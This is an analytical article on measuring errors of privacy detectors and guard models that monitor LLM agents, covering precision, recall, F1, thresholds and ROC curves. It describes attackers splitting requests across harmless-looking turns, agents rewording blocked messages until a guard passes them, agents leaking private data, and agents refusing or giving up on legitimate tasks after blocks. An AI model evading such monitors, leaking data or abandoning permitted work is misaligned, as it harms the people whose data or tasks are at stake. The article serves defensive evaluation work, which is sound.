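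Uppala's results for other scripts look far worse, with an F1 of 0.027 in Ukrainian and 0.038 in Farsi. That test used names from encyclopedia-style text, and even in English the filter's recall was only 0.281. Uppala attributes the low scores to unfamiliar text. But OpenAI intends the filter to leave public figures' names alone, and encyclopedias contain many of them, so some of these misses may be deliberate.

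### Tests by other researchers and by rivals

Uppala tested the filter without fine-tuning on 32 datasets, many of them synthetic, and required exact span matches. On most of the datasets designed for personal data, recall was between 0.70 and 0.85 and precision between 0.31 and 0.54. PII-Masking-300k was an exception, with an F1 of 0.855, though this was still below OpenAI's 0.926 for spans, perhaps partly because OpenAI had already removed some labels. English financial text was another exception, with a precision of 0.638 and a recall of 0.490. Uppala warns engineers to expect "false-positive rates" of 40–55% outside finance, but this seems to be the share of the filter's marks that are wrong, not the share of ordinary text that it marks.

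Tests on real documents showed the opposite pattern. *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) tested the filter at its default settings on more than 500 web pages, health records, legal documents and call transcripts. Precision was between 77% and 85%, but recall was only 38% on health records and 10% on web pages. At those rates, for every 1,000 tokens of labelled personal data on the web pages, the filter would miss about 900 and wrongly flag at most about 30 others.

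Steele works for Tonic.ai, which sells a competing detector and trains it on similar documents labelled to its own scheme. One miss Steele shows is a tea company's email address for customer orders, which OpenAI's definition of a private email address doesn't cover. Web pages contain many business contacts, so this difference in definitions could explain much of the low recall. Steele instead blames the default setting, claiming that the model card says it favours precision. The card doesn't say this, and in all three of OpenAI's tests the default gave higher recall than precision.

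Steele also tried 30 combinations of the settings on four short examples containing 15 labelled items. The most aggressive combination found 14 of the items, but it made five times as many marks as the default and labelled words such as "our" and "please" as private names. Four examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how quickly false alarms can increase when someone adjusts the settings to catch missed items.

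Companies with competing products have also tested Privacy Filter. John Snow Labs reports an F1 on clinical text of 0.55 for the filter and 0.95 for its own software. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), Hsu and Berlin of Cisco set each detector to raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data, then measured recall on two synthetic datasets. Privacy Filter detected 99% of email addresses in both datasets, and 95% of phone numbers in one and 87% in the other. In one of the datasets, it detected more phone numbers than Cisco's own detector, a result that is easier to trust because it goes against the testers' interest.

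Burkin ran the closest thing to an independent test on real text. He tested Privacy Filter at its default operating point on real nursing notes and hospital discharge summaries, with the patients' identifiers replaced by realistic substitutes. On the part of each collection he used for development, the filter found fewer identifiers than an openly available clinical model from Stanford and Penn. Burkin was also testing his own toolkit, but he had no obvious stake in how the other detectors ranked.

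The published tests don't establish whether Privacy Filter generally leans toward misses or false alarms, because at its default settings it leaned one way on SPY and the other way on Steele's web pages. Anyone deploying it needs to measure both kinds of error on their own text, as OpenAI recommends.

### What an agent inherits from its detector

Developers also build detectors into larger systems that guard agents. *AudAgent*, by Zheng, Chen and Hu, describes a monitor that compares an agent's actions with a privacy policy. The monitor depends on Presidio, an open-source framework originally developed by Microsoft, which combines fixed patterns with models that recognise names and places. A Presidio-based analyser first marks the sensitive data that the agent receives or sends. AudAgent then links each marked item to the policy's terms and checks whether the policy allows that use.

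The policy check can't examine an item that Presidio misses. Suppose the detector finds 70% of the data involved in violations and the policy check correctly judges 90% of what it receives. The whole system then catches 63% of violations (0.7 × 0.9), and even a perfect policy check couldn't raise that above 70%. False alarms are easier to correct, because the policy check can still clear an item that Presidio wrongly marked. This is a reason to favour recall in the first stage, as long as the second stage can handle the extra marks.

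False alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Burkin tested Presidio, combined with a clinical model and some fixed patterns, on nursing notes containing 844 identifiers. With all of Presidio's recognisers switched on, recall was 89.7% and precision 4.9%. Switching off three of them lowered recall to 87.7% and raised precision to 55.0%. Assuming about one mark per identifier found, the change missed around 17 more identifiers and removed about 14,000 false alarms.

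A later check can also discard correct marks. When Burkin had a language model review its own findings, precision rose by 3.3 points, but recall fell by 24.6.

Burkin's final results also show that F1 can be higher for the configuration that misses more identifiers. On a separate set of nursing notes with 889 identifiers, a configuration designed for recall found 98.9% of them at about 54% precision, and one designed for precision found 96.5% at 83.2% precision. The second has a much higher F1 (0.89 against 0.70), although it missed about 31 identifiers and the first missed only 10. Again assuming one mark per identifier, the first configuration raised about 27 more false alarms for each additional identifier it found. A hospital publishing its notes might accept that, but an agent that has to stop and ask about each mark would be very tedious to use.

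*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) rewrites the data in an agent's tool calls instead of blocking the calls. For example, it replaces a hospital's full address with the city's name before an agent requests a weather forecast. In 307 tool calls by three language models, it reduced privacy cost by between 81% and 92%, on a measure that weights each item by its sensitivity and by how far the user can trust the recipient.

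Li and Xu acknowledge that these reductions cover only the data their classifier detects. Its recall ranged from 0.43 for direct identifiers, such as email addresses and Social Security numbers, to 0.70 for locations. So even if ToolMinimize removed 90% of the direct identifiers it detected, it would remove only about 39% of all of them. The paper gives a bound on the cost of the missed data:

Cost of missed data ≤ sum over data types of (1 − recall) × number of unnecessary items × sensitivity × exposure

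Exposure here is the weight for how far the user can trust the recipient. If every missed item is unnecessary for the task, which is the worst case, the bound is 4.09 per scenario on Li and Xu's benchmark. The value they measured after rewriting was 0.59, about a seventh of that. Adding a model that recognises names raised recall for direct identifiers from 0.435 to 0.739 and added 26 milliseconds to the typical delay, so the low recall is partly fixable.

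ToolMinimize also raises false alarms. Its classifier detected sensitive data in 4 of 20 harmless scenarios, and ToolMinimize rewrote the data in 2 of those 4. Twenty scenarios are too few for a precise rate. In a separate test of 20 complete tasks, 4 failed, all because ToolMinimize had removed an address that a map service needed.

### Correct marks on an improper disclosure

Even a detector with better recall would miss some disclosures, because they contain nothing it would recognise as personal. Li and Xu give the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The cancer centre's name isn't a personal identifier, but sending it to a weather service suggests that the user has cancer.

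A detector can also label every word correctly and still not prevent a violation. Privacy Filter has no category for health conditions, so the correct output for "Maria has epilepsy" marks "Maria" as a private name and leaves the other two words as background. That output would have a precision, recall and F1 of 1. If a guard masks the name in the email to Maria's employer, the employer still learns the diagnosis, because the email comes from Maria's account. If the guard masks the name in the email to the clinic, the clinic may not know whom the appointment is for. OpenAI describes the filter as one component of a larger system, which has to decide what to do with each span.

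## How do guards that judge an agent's disclosures divide their errors?

A guard that judges disclosures in context considers the recipient and the purpose as well as the text. Developers can test such a guard by scoring its verdicts on a fixed set of requests or actions, which gives precision, recall and F1. They can also connect it to a running agent and measure how often the agent leaks data and how well it completes its tasks. Published verdict scores are often incomplete, and a good score doesn't guarantee good results with a running agent.

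### How the main designs work

The simplest design is a second language model that reviews each outgoing tool call. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. When the agent proposes an action that would pass information to someone else, such as sending an email, the guard reads the agent's history and the draft, and answers "allow" or "block". After a block, the agent receives only an error message about privacy violations and has to work out what to change.

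*Privacy in Action* (2025) introduced PrivacyChecker, which splits the judgment into smaller steps. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* explains that a single prompt has the model list each flow of information using the five parameters of contextual integrity, then mark each flow "allow" or "withhold" and give a reason. Developers can add rules, such as keeping phone numbers private, and can put the prompt in the agent's general instructions, in particular tools, or in a separate check that runs before the agent acts. Only the separate check is a guardrail in the strict sense, because a prompt in the general instructions makes the agent check itself.

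*PriGuardAgent* describes a guard that is itself an agent. A planner chooses which analysis tools to run based on the situation, including a personal-data detector, a check on whether the task needs the data, and a check against privacy rules. A memory supplies successful analyses of earlier cases as a guide. For Maria's email to her employer, the check on what the task needs could find that the employer has to know the date of her absence but not the diagnosis.

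NeuroFilter doesn't need a second language model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Das and Fioretto, who developed *NeuroFilter*, record the activations at one layer for two kinds of prompt, those that seek an improper disclosure and benign ones. They then fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to tell the two apart. This gives a list of weights, w. For a new prompt with activations a, the guard computes a score:

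s = a · w

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the score reaches the threshold, the guard stops the agent before it responds.

An attacker can get around this by spreading a request over several harmless-looking messages. For conversations, NeuroFilter therefore tracks how the activations change from one turn to the next. With a second list of weights, v, trained on such changes, the score after turn t is:

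C = (a₁ − a₀) · v + (a₂ − a₁) · v + … + (aₜ − aₜ₋₁) · v

A conversation that keeps moving in the direction typical of attacks eventually crosses the threshold, even if no single message would.

NeuroFilter's labels are based on what a prompt is meant to obtain. A prompt counts as an attack even if the agent would have refused it, so NeuroFilter's recall is the share of attacks it catches, not the share of violations. The guard also isn't designed for agents that overshare after an innocent request, as many did in AgentCIScope.

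Wen and colleagues propose Contextualized Defense Instructing, which gives the agent advice before it acts. When the agent reads something new, such as an incoming email, a small separate model reads it too and writes an instruction for the agent, for example to decline a request for someone's credit score but confirm the time of a meeting. This model never flags anything, so it has no precision, recall or F1 of its own, and only a test with a running agent can measure how well it works.

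### What PriGuardAgent's F1 leaves open

PriGuardAgent's developers tested it on PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark by Shao and colleagues with 493 invented scenarios. Each one gives an agent an instruction and a record of what the agent has already read. Each scenario also lists the sensitive facts in that record, for checking afterwards whether the agent's action revealed any of them. In one scenario, the agent answers a message from the user's father about her day, after reading notes on a confidential legal case.

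The abstract of *PriGuardAgent* reports average F1 scores across agents that run on Llama3, Mistral and Zephyr, but not the precision, the recall or the share of leaks in the test. Because precision can't exceed 1, an F1 score of F still means that recall is at least F/(2 − F).

| Guard | Average F1 | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| PriGuardAgent | 0.715 | 0.56 |
| Language models with a privacy prompt | 0.629 | 0.46 |
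| WildGuard | 0.284 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.162 | 0.09 |

The same limit applies to precision. An F1 of 0.715 could therefore come from a guard that catches 56% of leaks with no false alarms, or from one that catches every leak but is wrong about 44% of the actions it flags.

The missing prevalence matters just as much, because it determines the F1 a guard would get by flagging everything. Microsoft reports that, on PrivacyLens, an agent running on Mistral-7B leaked in 47.9% of cases and one running on Llama-3.1-8B in 18.2%. If PriGuardAgent's test had similar shares of leaks, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.65 for the Mistral agent and 0.31 for the Llama agent. An F1 of 0.715 would be a small improvement over 0.65 but a large one over 0.31.

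The low scores of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are easier to interpret. On a balanced test set, a guard with an F1 of 0.284 can't have a recall above 0.33, and one with an F1 of 0.162 can't have a recall above 0.18. Both are general safety guards designed mainly to detect harmful content, and a polite email that reveals a diagnosis doesn't look dangerous.

Other tests suggest that general safety training carries over poorly to privacy. Das and Fioretto trained a probe on ordinary harmful prompts and tested it on privacy attacks. Its accuracy did not exceed 65% at any layer, while guessing would give about 50%. When Wen and colleagues used gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, as a reviewing guard, the agent withheld 60.7% of the items it was supposed to protect. With gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, the safety version of the same model, the agent withheld 41.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the safety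 version, which relies on a detailed written policy that the test didn't supply.

### NeuroFilter, Llama Guard 4 and an agentic firewall

Das and Fioretto report both kinds of error for several guards on CMPL Insurance, a synthetic scenario in which an agent may share only some facts about a person with an insurance representative. They compare NeuroFilter with Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, whose hazard categories include privacy. They also test an agentic firewall, a design by Abdelnabi and colleagues in which language models filter incoming messages, the data available to the agent, and its replies.

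| Test | Guard | Attacks missed | Effect on benign use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0% of prompts flagged |
| Single prompts | Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 75.69% of prompts flagged |
| Whole conversations | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0.05% flagged, as published |
| Whole conversations | Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% of conversations flagged |
| Whole conversations | Agentic firewall | 2.5% | Task completion cut from 100% to 0% |

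On single prompts, Llama Guard 4's only errors were false alarms. Given 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, it would catch every attack and raise about 757 false alarms, for a precision of 0.57 (1,000/1,757) and an F1 of about 0.73 (2,000/2,757). That F1 is slightly higher than PriGuardAgent's, although the two tests aren't comparable. A guard that blocks three out of four legitimate requests would be unusable, but its F1 looks respectable because flagging every prompt would already score 0.67.

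Over whole conversations, Llama Guard 4 both missed attacks and flagged benign conversations. Its recall was 0.35 and its false positive rate was 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.30 on a balanced set. Reversing every verdict would have given better results, with a recall of 0.65 and no false alarms. Das and Fioretto attribute the missed attacks to each message looking harmless, and the false alarms to the model failing to account for the fact that the information requested in benign conversations was appropriate to share.

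A guard also has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. An attack in this test counts as missed only if the guard flags none of its 20 turns. If the same rule applies to benign conversations, a guard that wrongly flags 10% of turns would flag about 88% of benign 20-turn conversations, assuming its errors are independent.

Das and Fioretto's table lists 100% for the firewall in the same column as Llama Guard 4's false positive rate, but the firewall's figure is the share of benign tasks the agent couldn't finish. The agent failed all of them because the firewall's data filter removed all the key facts about the person, including those the task needed. The firewall may not have flagged any benign conversations, so its precision and F1 are unknown.

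NeuroFilter's near-perfect scores warrant caution. All the data is synthetic, and Das and Fioretto adapted the rival guards to the scenario themselves. They gave Llama Guard 4 the privacy rules as text but trained NeuroFilter on examples from the same scenario. The 16,000 cases in the single-prompt test combine only 80 prompts with 200 invented profiles. The researchers made sure that no pair of prompt and profile appeared in both training and testing, but a prompt from the training set could still appear in the test with another profile.

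The conversation test is small, with 80 conversations split equally between training and testing. If half of the 40 test conversations were attacks, a guard that missed none of those 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ten other random splits gave similar results, but they reused the same 80 conversations. The published false alarm rate of 0.05% is impossible with so few conversations, since a single false alarm would make the rate more than 1%. The 0.05 may have been meant as a fraction, which would be 5%.

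NeuroFilter also needs separate training for each setting. Das and Fioretto found almost no similarity between the weights for the insurance scenario and those for a scheduling scenario, so a guard trained for one scenario would probably be useless in the other. NeuroFilter's main advantage is speed. It adds about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 0.38 seconds for Llama Guard 4 and 2.8 seconds for the firewall.

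### Testing a guard with a running agent

The second way of testing connects the guard to an agent and examines the agent's final action. The leak rate is the share of tasks in which that action reveals protected information. Helpfulness measures how well the action carries out the user's instruction, usually on a scale from 0 to 3. In most of these tests, language models judge both, so the results depend on how reliable those judges are.

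Missed leaks keep the leak rate up and false alarms reduce helpfulness, but both measures also depend on the agent, so neither is an error rate of the guard. If a guard blocked a share R of all leaks and changed nothing else, the leak rate would fall from L to L × (1 − R), and the relative fall would equal R, the guard's recall. In practice, the agent also changes its behaviour, so the relative fall is only a rough guide to recall.

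Two of the guards tested this way can rewrite a disclosure instead of blocking it. *Guardian Agent Flow* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, GuardianAgentFlow, which intercepts each outgoing request. One component looks for restrictions in the user's instruction, such as "do not send this request". Another uses the website's privacy policy to decide whether to allow, rewrite or withhold the request, and lists what to protect and what the task requires. If the two disagree, the stricter decision applies. A third component then rewrites the request, and a fourth checks the result and can send it back, for up to three rounds.

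In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) have agents carry out 389 PrivacyLens scenarios with real email, chat and calendar software. Their guard, AgentPrivAudit, lists the information flows in everything the agent reads. Before the agent sends anything, the guard allows each flow, makes it more general, or blocks it.

| Guard | Agent | Leak rate before | Leak rate after | Relative fall | Helpfulness |
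|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 75% | Not stated |
| PrivacyChecker | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 80% | Not stated |
| GuardianAgentFlow | Qwen3.8-27B | 35.0% | 16.6% | 53% | 86.0% to 82.9% of tasks |
| AgentPrivAudit | Average of five | 46.8% | 17.8% | 62% | 2.60 to 2.59 out of 3 |

Much of PrivacyChecker's lead in the table probably comes from differences between the tests. When Yang and colleagues ran their own adaptation of PrivacyChecker on the same 453 PrivacyLens cases as GuardianAgentFlow, it had a leak rate of 18.4% and helped in 82.6% of tasks, very close to GuardianAgentFlow's figures.

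The result also depends on how complicated the task is. Microsoft tested PrivacyChecker with OpenAI's o3 in live versions of the scenarios. PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate by 72% in workflows with two tools, from 24.3% to 6.7%, but by only 42% in workflows with three, from 28.6% to 16.7%.

AgentPrivAudit shows how much the leak rate depends on the guard's definition of a leak. Wang and Zhang kept the rest of the system fixed and changed only the test the guard applied to each flow. The leak rate was 26.5% when the test was whether the information identified someone other than the user, 19.7% when it was whether the task needed the information, and 17.8% when it was whether the disclosure suited the recipient and purpose. The guard's first stage limits all three versions, because the second stage can judge only the protected items that the first stage lists. In the version that tests for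 recipient and purpose, the first stage listed only 70.5% of the protected items the agent had read.

### A low leak rate can mean that the agent does nothing

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues removed the component that decides what to protect and what the task requires. The leak rate fell to 7.7%, less than half the full system's rate, but the agent helped in only 23.2% of tasks. Ranking guards by leak rate alone would therefore put this version above the full system.

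Comparing agents by leak rate is risky for the same reason. In Microsoft's tests, Llama-3.1-8B leaked much less than Qwen2.5-14B (18.2% against 52.9%), but it also scored lower on helpfulness (1.05 out of 3 against 2.37). It may have leaked less partly because it failed to do the work. A prompt that made Mistral-7B reason about privacy first reduced its leak rate from 47.9% to 28.8%, but also reduced its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17.

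Helpfulness alone is also misleading, because an action can help the user while leaking someone's data. Yang and colleagues therefore report joint success, the share of tasks in which the agent helps without leaking. The unguarded agent helped in 86.0% of tasks but achieved joint success in only 52.0%, so in 34.0% it helped but leaked data. GuardianAgentFlow raised joint success to 66.4%, while the version with the missing component achieved only 15.9%.

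Yang and colleagues also report a block rate, which was 8.8% both with GuardianAgentFlow and with no guard. It therefore doesn't isolate the guard's mistakes, as a false positive rate would.

Another of their tests, which separates the errors more clearly, uses 579 constructed web requests that people labelled as fine to send, fine to send without a private detail, or not to be sent. A comparison guard that read the website's full privacy policy withheld 91.7% of the forbidden requests. But it succeeded on only 30.8% of those that needed a detail removed, compared with 92.8% for GuardianAgentFlow. Both guards sent every request that needed no change. An F1 score based only on whether a guard intervened could miss this difference, because it doesn't measure whether the rewritten request is still useful.

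### Why correct blocks can still cost helpfulness

Wen and colleagues compare blocking with advice in simulations between three agents. One agent sends another a mixture of private and shareable facts about a person, and the third tries to obtain all of them. A test with 100 unseen scenarios gave these results after the researchers had optimised each defence:

| Defence | Private items withheld | Shareable items shared | Appropriate disclosure |
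|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% | 66.3% |
| Guard that reviews each message | 83.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% |
| Privacy instructions in the agent's prompt | 85.1% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Advice before each action | 94.2% | 80.6% | 86.5% |

If withholding an item counts as flagging it, the first column of results is the combined recall of the agent and its defence, and the second is 100% minus their false positive rate. With the reviewing guard, for example, recall is 83.6% and the false positive rate is 31.0%. The agent is responsible for many of these false positives, since it failed to share 19.3% of shareable items even without a defence.

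The last column is an F1 score with shareable items as the positive class, so an agent that shares everything scores 66.7% when there are equal numbers of private and shareable items. The effect of this choice appears in a smaller test in which Wen and colleagues gave the attacker better strategies, such as inventing an urgent deadline. The share of private items that the undefended agent withheld fell from 35.5% to 8.8%, but its appropriate disclosure score rose slightly, from 66.1% to 66.3%.

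The reviewing guard's loss of helpfulness is the clearest evidence that good verdicts aren't enough. Wen and colleagues trained the guard by rewarding it for correct verdicts, which were blocking a leaking message or allowing a clean one. On the unseen scenarios, this training reduced the share of shareable items that reached the recipient from 79.3% to 69.0%.

Correct verdicts can cause this loss when one message mixes both kinds of information. In one case, an event organiser asks for the time of a speaker's session and her credit score. If the agent drafts a message with both, the guard is right to block it, and the block counts as a caught leak with no false alarm. But the organiser still needs the session time. Wen and colleagues found that agents often didn't know which part had caused the block, so they kept resending messages until they gave up and shared nothing. An adviser avoids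 this problem by telling the agent which item to leave out.

The harm a block does also depends on how well the agent recovers from it. Adding the same trained guard lowered the percentage of shareable items that the agent shared from 85.3% to 79.6% with gpt-4.1, and from 72.8% to 49.6% with the weaker gpt-4.1-nano. The guard's F1 might differ somewhat between the two agents because they write different messages, but a score for the guard alone can't show how well each agent handles an error message.

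### Retrying, rephrasing and giving up

Wang and Zhang trace one task in which an agent rephrases its message until nothing useful is left. A colleague asks about a patient's appointment in a public team channel. The guard's first stage clears the appointment time for sharing. The agent drafts a reply calling the appointment a follow-up for ongoing care, and the guard rejects it because other people can read the channel. The guard also rejects the next draft, which confirms only that the appointment is next Thursday. The agent finally replies that it can't share appointment details there. All three judges find no leak in this reply and give it 0 for helpfulness.

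Outcomes like this seem to be fairly rare. With the guard, 11.1% of actions scored 0 for helpfulness, compared with 12.4% without it. But the average helpfulness score can't show that the guard has ruined some tasks if the agent does better on others.

A calculation with Guards A and B shows how much an agent's response to a block can matter. Both guards have an F1 of 0.80 on 200 violations and 800 permitted actions. In the first case, the agent gives up whenever a guard blocks it. In the second, it rewords the message without removing any information, and makes up to five attempts in total. The calculation assumes that each new wording has the same chance of passing as the first.

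| Agent's response to a block | Guard A: leaks | Guard A: permitted actions lost | Guard B: leaks | Guard B: permitted actions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 10 | 85 | 60 | 10 |
| Rewords, up to five attempts | 45 | 0 | 166 | 0 |

Guard A catches 95% of leaks on each attempt, so it stops all five attempts 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). Guard B, with a recall of 0.70, stops all five 17% of the time. Rewording also gets almost every permitted message through eventually, which removes Guard B's main advantage, its low number of false alarms.

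These figures probably overstate the risk, since a guard is likely to judge similar wordings alike. Real agents may also remove the improper detail when they rewrite a blocked message, which produces a useful reply without a leak. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that agents do this more reliably when they know which detail to remove.

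## Why does the ranking of guard models change with the threshold?

A guard that scores actions has a different recall, precision and F1 at each threshold, so a published F1 describes only one setting. The ranking of two guards can change with the threshold for three reasons. Developers may ship equally good guards with different default thresholds. One guard may be better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. Or researchers may tune the threshold on the test data for some guards but not for others.

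Most of the evidence comes from general safety guards, which look for violence, hate speech and similar content. A few researchers have varied the threshold on privacy data, but only for one model at a time. No published test seems to compare several privacy guards across a range of thresholds. The same statistics apply to both kinds of guard, but the effects could be larger or smaller for privacy guards.

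### Two curves for one guard

Suppose Guard C's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each type of action, with a mean of 0 for permitted actions, a mean of 2 for violations, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. At a threshold of 1, it flags 84.1% of violations and 15.9% of permitted actions. At a threshold of 2.33, it flags 37% of violations and 1% of permitted actions.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the guard flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Flagging at random gives a diagonal line between the two corners. The better the guard, the closer its curve comes to the top left.

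The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted action. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect guard. For Guard C, the violation's score minus the permitted action's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive 92.1% of the time and the area is 0.921.

A precision-recall curve shows precision at each level of recall. Flagging at random gives a precision equal to the share of actions that are violations, so this curve moves when that share changes, while the ROC curve doesn't. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) notes that a ROC curve can look too favourable when permitted actions greatly outnumber violations.

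When two guards have the same recall on the same test set, the one with fewer false alarms has both the lower false positive rate and the higher precision. The ROC and precision-recall curves therefore always rank the guards the same way at a given recall. If two guards' ROC curves cross, their precision-recall curves cross at the same recall.

An F1 score comes from a single point on these curves. On 200 violations and 800 permitted actions, Guard C's F1 is 0.53 at a threshold of 2.33, 0.71 at 1.4 and 0.59 at 0.52. Guards A and B could be the same guard at two thresholds, because Guard A has a higher recall and a higher false positive rate than Guard B, and lowering Guard B's threshold would raise both.

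### Different default thresholds

Suppose two companies sell Guard C under different names, one with a default threshold of 2.33 and the other with 1.4. A buyer who compares their F1 scores, 0.53 and 0.71, would conclude that the second product is much better, even though both use the same model.

Real guards seem to behave similarly. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Guards usually flag a text when its score reaches 0.5. When the researchers varied this threshold for three models, the F1 of Google's ShieldGemma (9B) and Meta's LlamaGuard 3 (8B) peaked at around 0.1.

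If a guard's scores are accurate probabilities, its F1 peaks at a threshold equal to half its best F1. These two guards peak at 0.1, which suggests that their scores understate the risk. If their best F1 is about 0.8, roughly 40% of the prompts they score at 0.1 are harmful.

The third model, Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 (27B), had almost the same F1 at every threshold. Its scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes changed few decisions.

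The results for English prompts show how much default settings can affect a ranking:

| Guard | Area under precision-recall curve | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 0.939 | 0.841 | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.920 | 0.870 | 31.9% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.860 | 0.686 | 13.5% |
| LionGuard 2 | 0.856 | 0.811 | 46.2% |

ShieldGemma and LionGuard 2 have almost the same area under the curve, but LionGuard 2 has a much higher F1. The published rates fit a test with 251 safe and 349 harmful prompts, which would mean that ShieldGemma caught about 57% of the harmful prompts and LionGuard 2 about 91%. A guard that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's at its default threshold, even though ShieldGemma's scores separate harmful from safe prompts about as well overall as LionGuard 2's. The similar areas make the default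 threshold a likely cause of most of the F1 gap, though they don't prove that the two guards are equally good at every threshold.

LlamaGuard 3 has the largest area of the 22 guards in this comparison but only the tenth-highest F1. The nine guards with a higher F1 each flagged between 25% and 44% of the safe prompts, at least twice the share that LlamaGuard 3 flagged.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 guards, each at one setting, on 79,331 texts and ranks them by recall. The test excluded privacy violations. Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first. It labels texts "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the ranking counts "controversial" as unsafe. The paper also reports Qwen Guard's results with "controversial" counted as safe, which works like raising a threshold. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published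 recall, precision and numbers of texts.

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46.0% | 0.756 |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 6.9% | 0.613 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.586 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3% | 11.0% | 0.468 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20B) | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.380 |

This choice moves Qwen Guard from first to tenth by recall. But even at the stricter setting, it catches more harmful texts and flags fewer safe ones than the last three guards in the table.

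Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger guards aren't safer, pointing out that GPT-OSS Safeguard missed 75% of harmful texts. Part of that low recall comes from its setting, since it flagged 7.2% of safe texts while Qwen Guard flagged 46.0%. But the setting doesn't explain everything, because Qwen Guard still caught nearly twice as many harmful texts as GPT-OSS Safeguard at almost the same false positive rate.

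Two other results in the same paper aren't evidence about the guards' thresholds, though they may look like it. The first is a set of areas under the ROC curve, which the researchers calculated from final verdicts instead of scores. Each published area therefore equals the average of recall and 1 minus the false positive rate at a single threshold. Calculated that way, Guard C's area would be 0.68 at a threshold of 2.33 and 0.84 at a threshold of 1, although its true area is 0.921. The second is a "threshold sensitivity" analysis in which the ranking by recall barely changed. The researchers varied the toxicity score at which a text counts as harmful, but didn't vary the guards' own thresholds.

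Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made with NVIDIA, ranks guards by their average F1 on three datasets. It also plots recall against specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. NVIDIA makes several of the guards, but Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

Each guard is a single point on this chart because the testers converted every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", but some comparisons are still possible. If one guard has both higher recall and a lower false positive rate, its curve must pass above the other's at that lower rate, because raising the other guard's threshold to reach that rate can't increase its recall. If one guard has higher recall but also a higher false positive rate, the chart can't show whether the two differ in quality or only in their settings.

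### Curves that cross

Changing the default thresholds can't settle every comparison, because some guards really are better in one range and worse in another. Suppose Guard D scores permitted actions exactly as Guard C does, but its scores for violations have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Its average scores for the two kinds of action are further apart than Guard C's, but its scores for violations are much more spread out.

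| False positive rate | Threshold | Guard C: recall | Guard D: recall | Guard C: F1 | Guard D: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 75% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 15.9% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 93% | 89% | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The F1 scores again assume 200 violations and 800 permitted actions. The curves cross where both guards have the same recall at the same threshold t. A guard's recall depends on how many standard deviations t is below the mean score of its violations. This distance is 2 − t for Guard C and (3 − t)/2 for Guard D. The two distances are equal at t = 1, where both guards have a false positive rate of 15.9%.

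Guard D does better at high thresholds because it scores half of violations above 3, compared with 16% for Guard C. Only about 1 in 700 permitted actions scores that high. Guard C does better at low thresholds because it scores only 2.3% of violations below 0, the average score for a permitted action, compared with 6.7% for Guard D.

Guard C has a larger area under the ROC curve than Guard D (0.921 against 0.910), but Guard D can reach a higher F1 on this test (0.78 against 0.71). A developer's choice would therefore depend on which measure they compared. The area gives equal weight to all false positive rates, and 84% of that range lies above the rate where the two curves cross. Much of Guard C's advantage in area therefore comes from settings at which it would hold up a large share of legitimate work.

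Chegini and colleagues found this pattern in real curves. They had language models classify texts as safe or unsafe, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The table shows averages over nine datasets for Qwen2.5 (32B), a general-purpose model without extra safety training.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 81.8% | 80.5% |
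| Area under the ROC curve | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Recall at 3% | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| Recall at 5% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Recall at 15% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

Reasoning gives a slightly larger area under the curve despite lower recall at low false positive rates, so its recall must be higher at some larger false positive rates.

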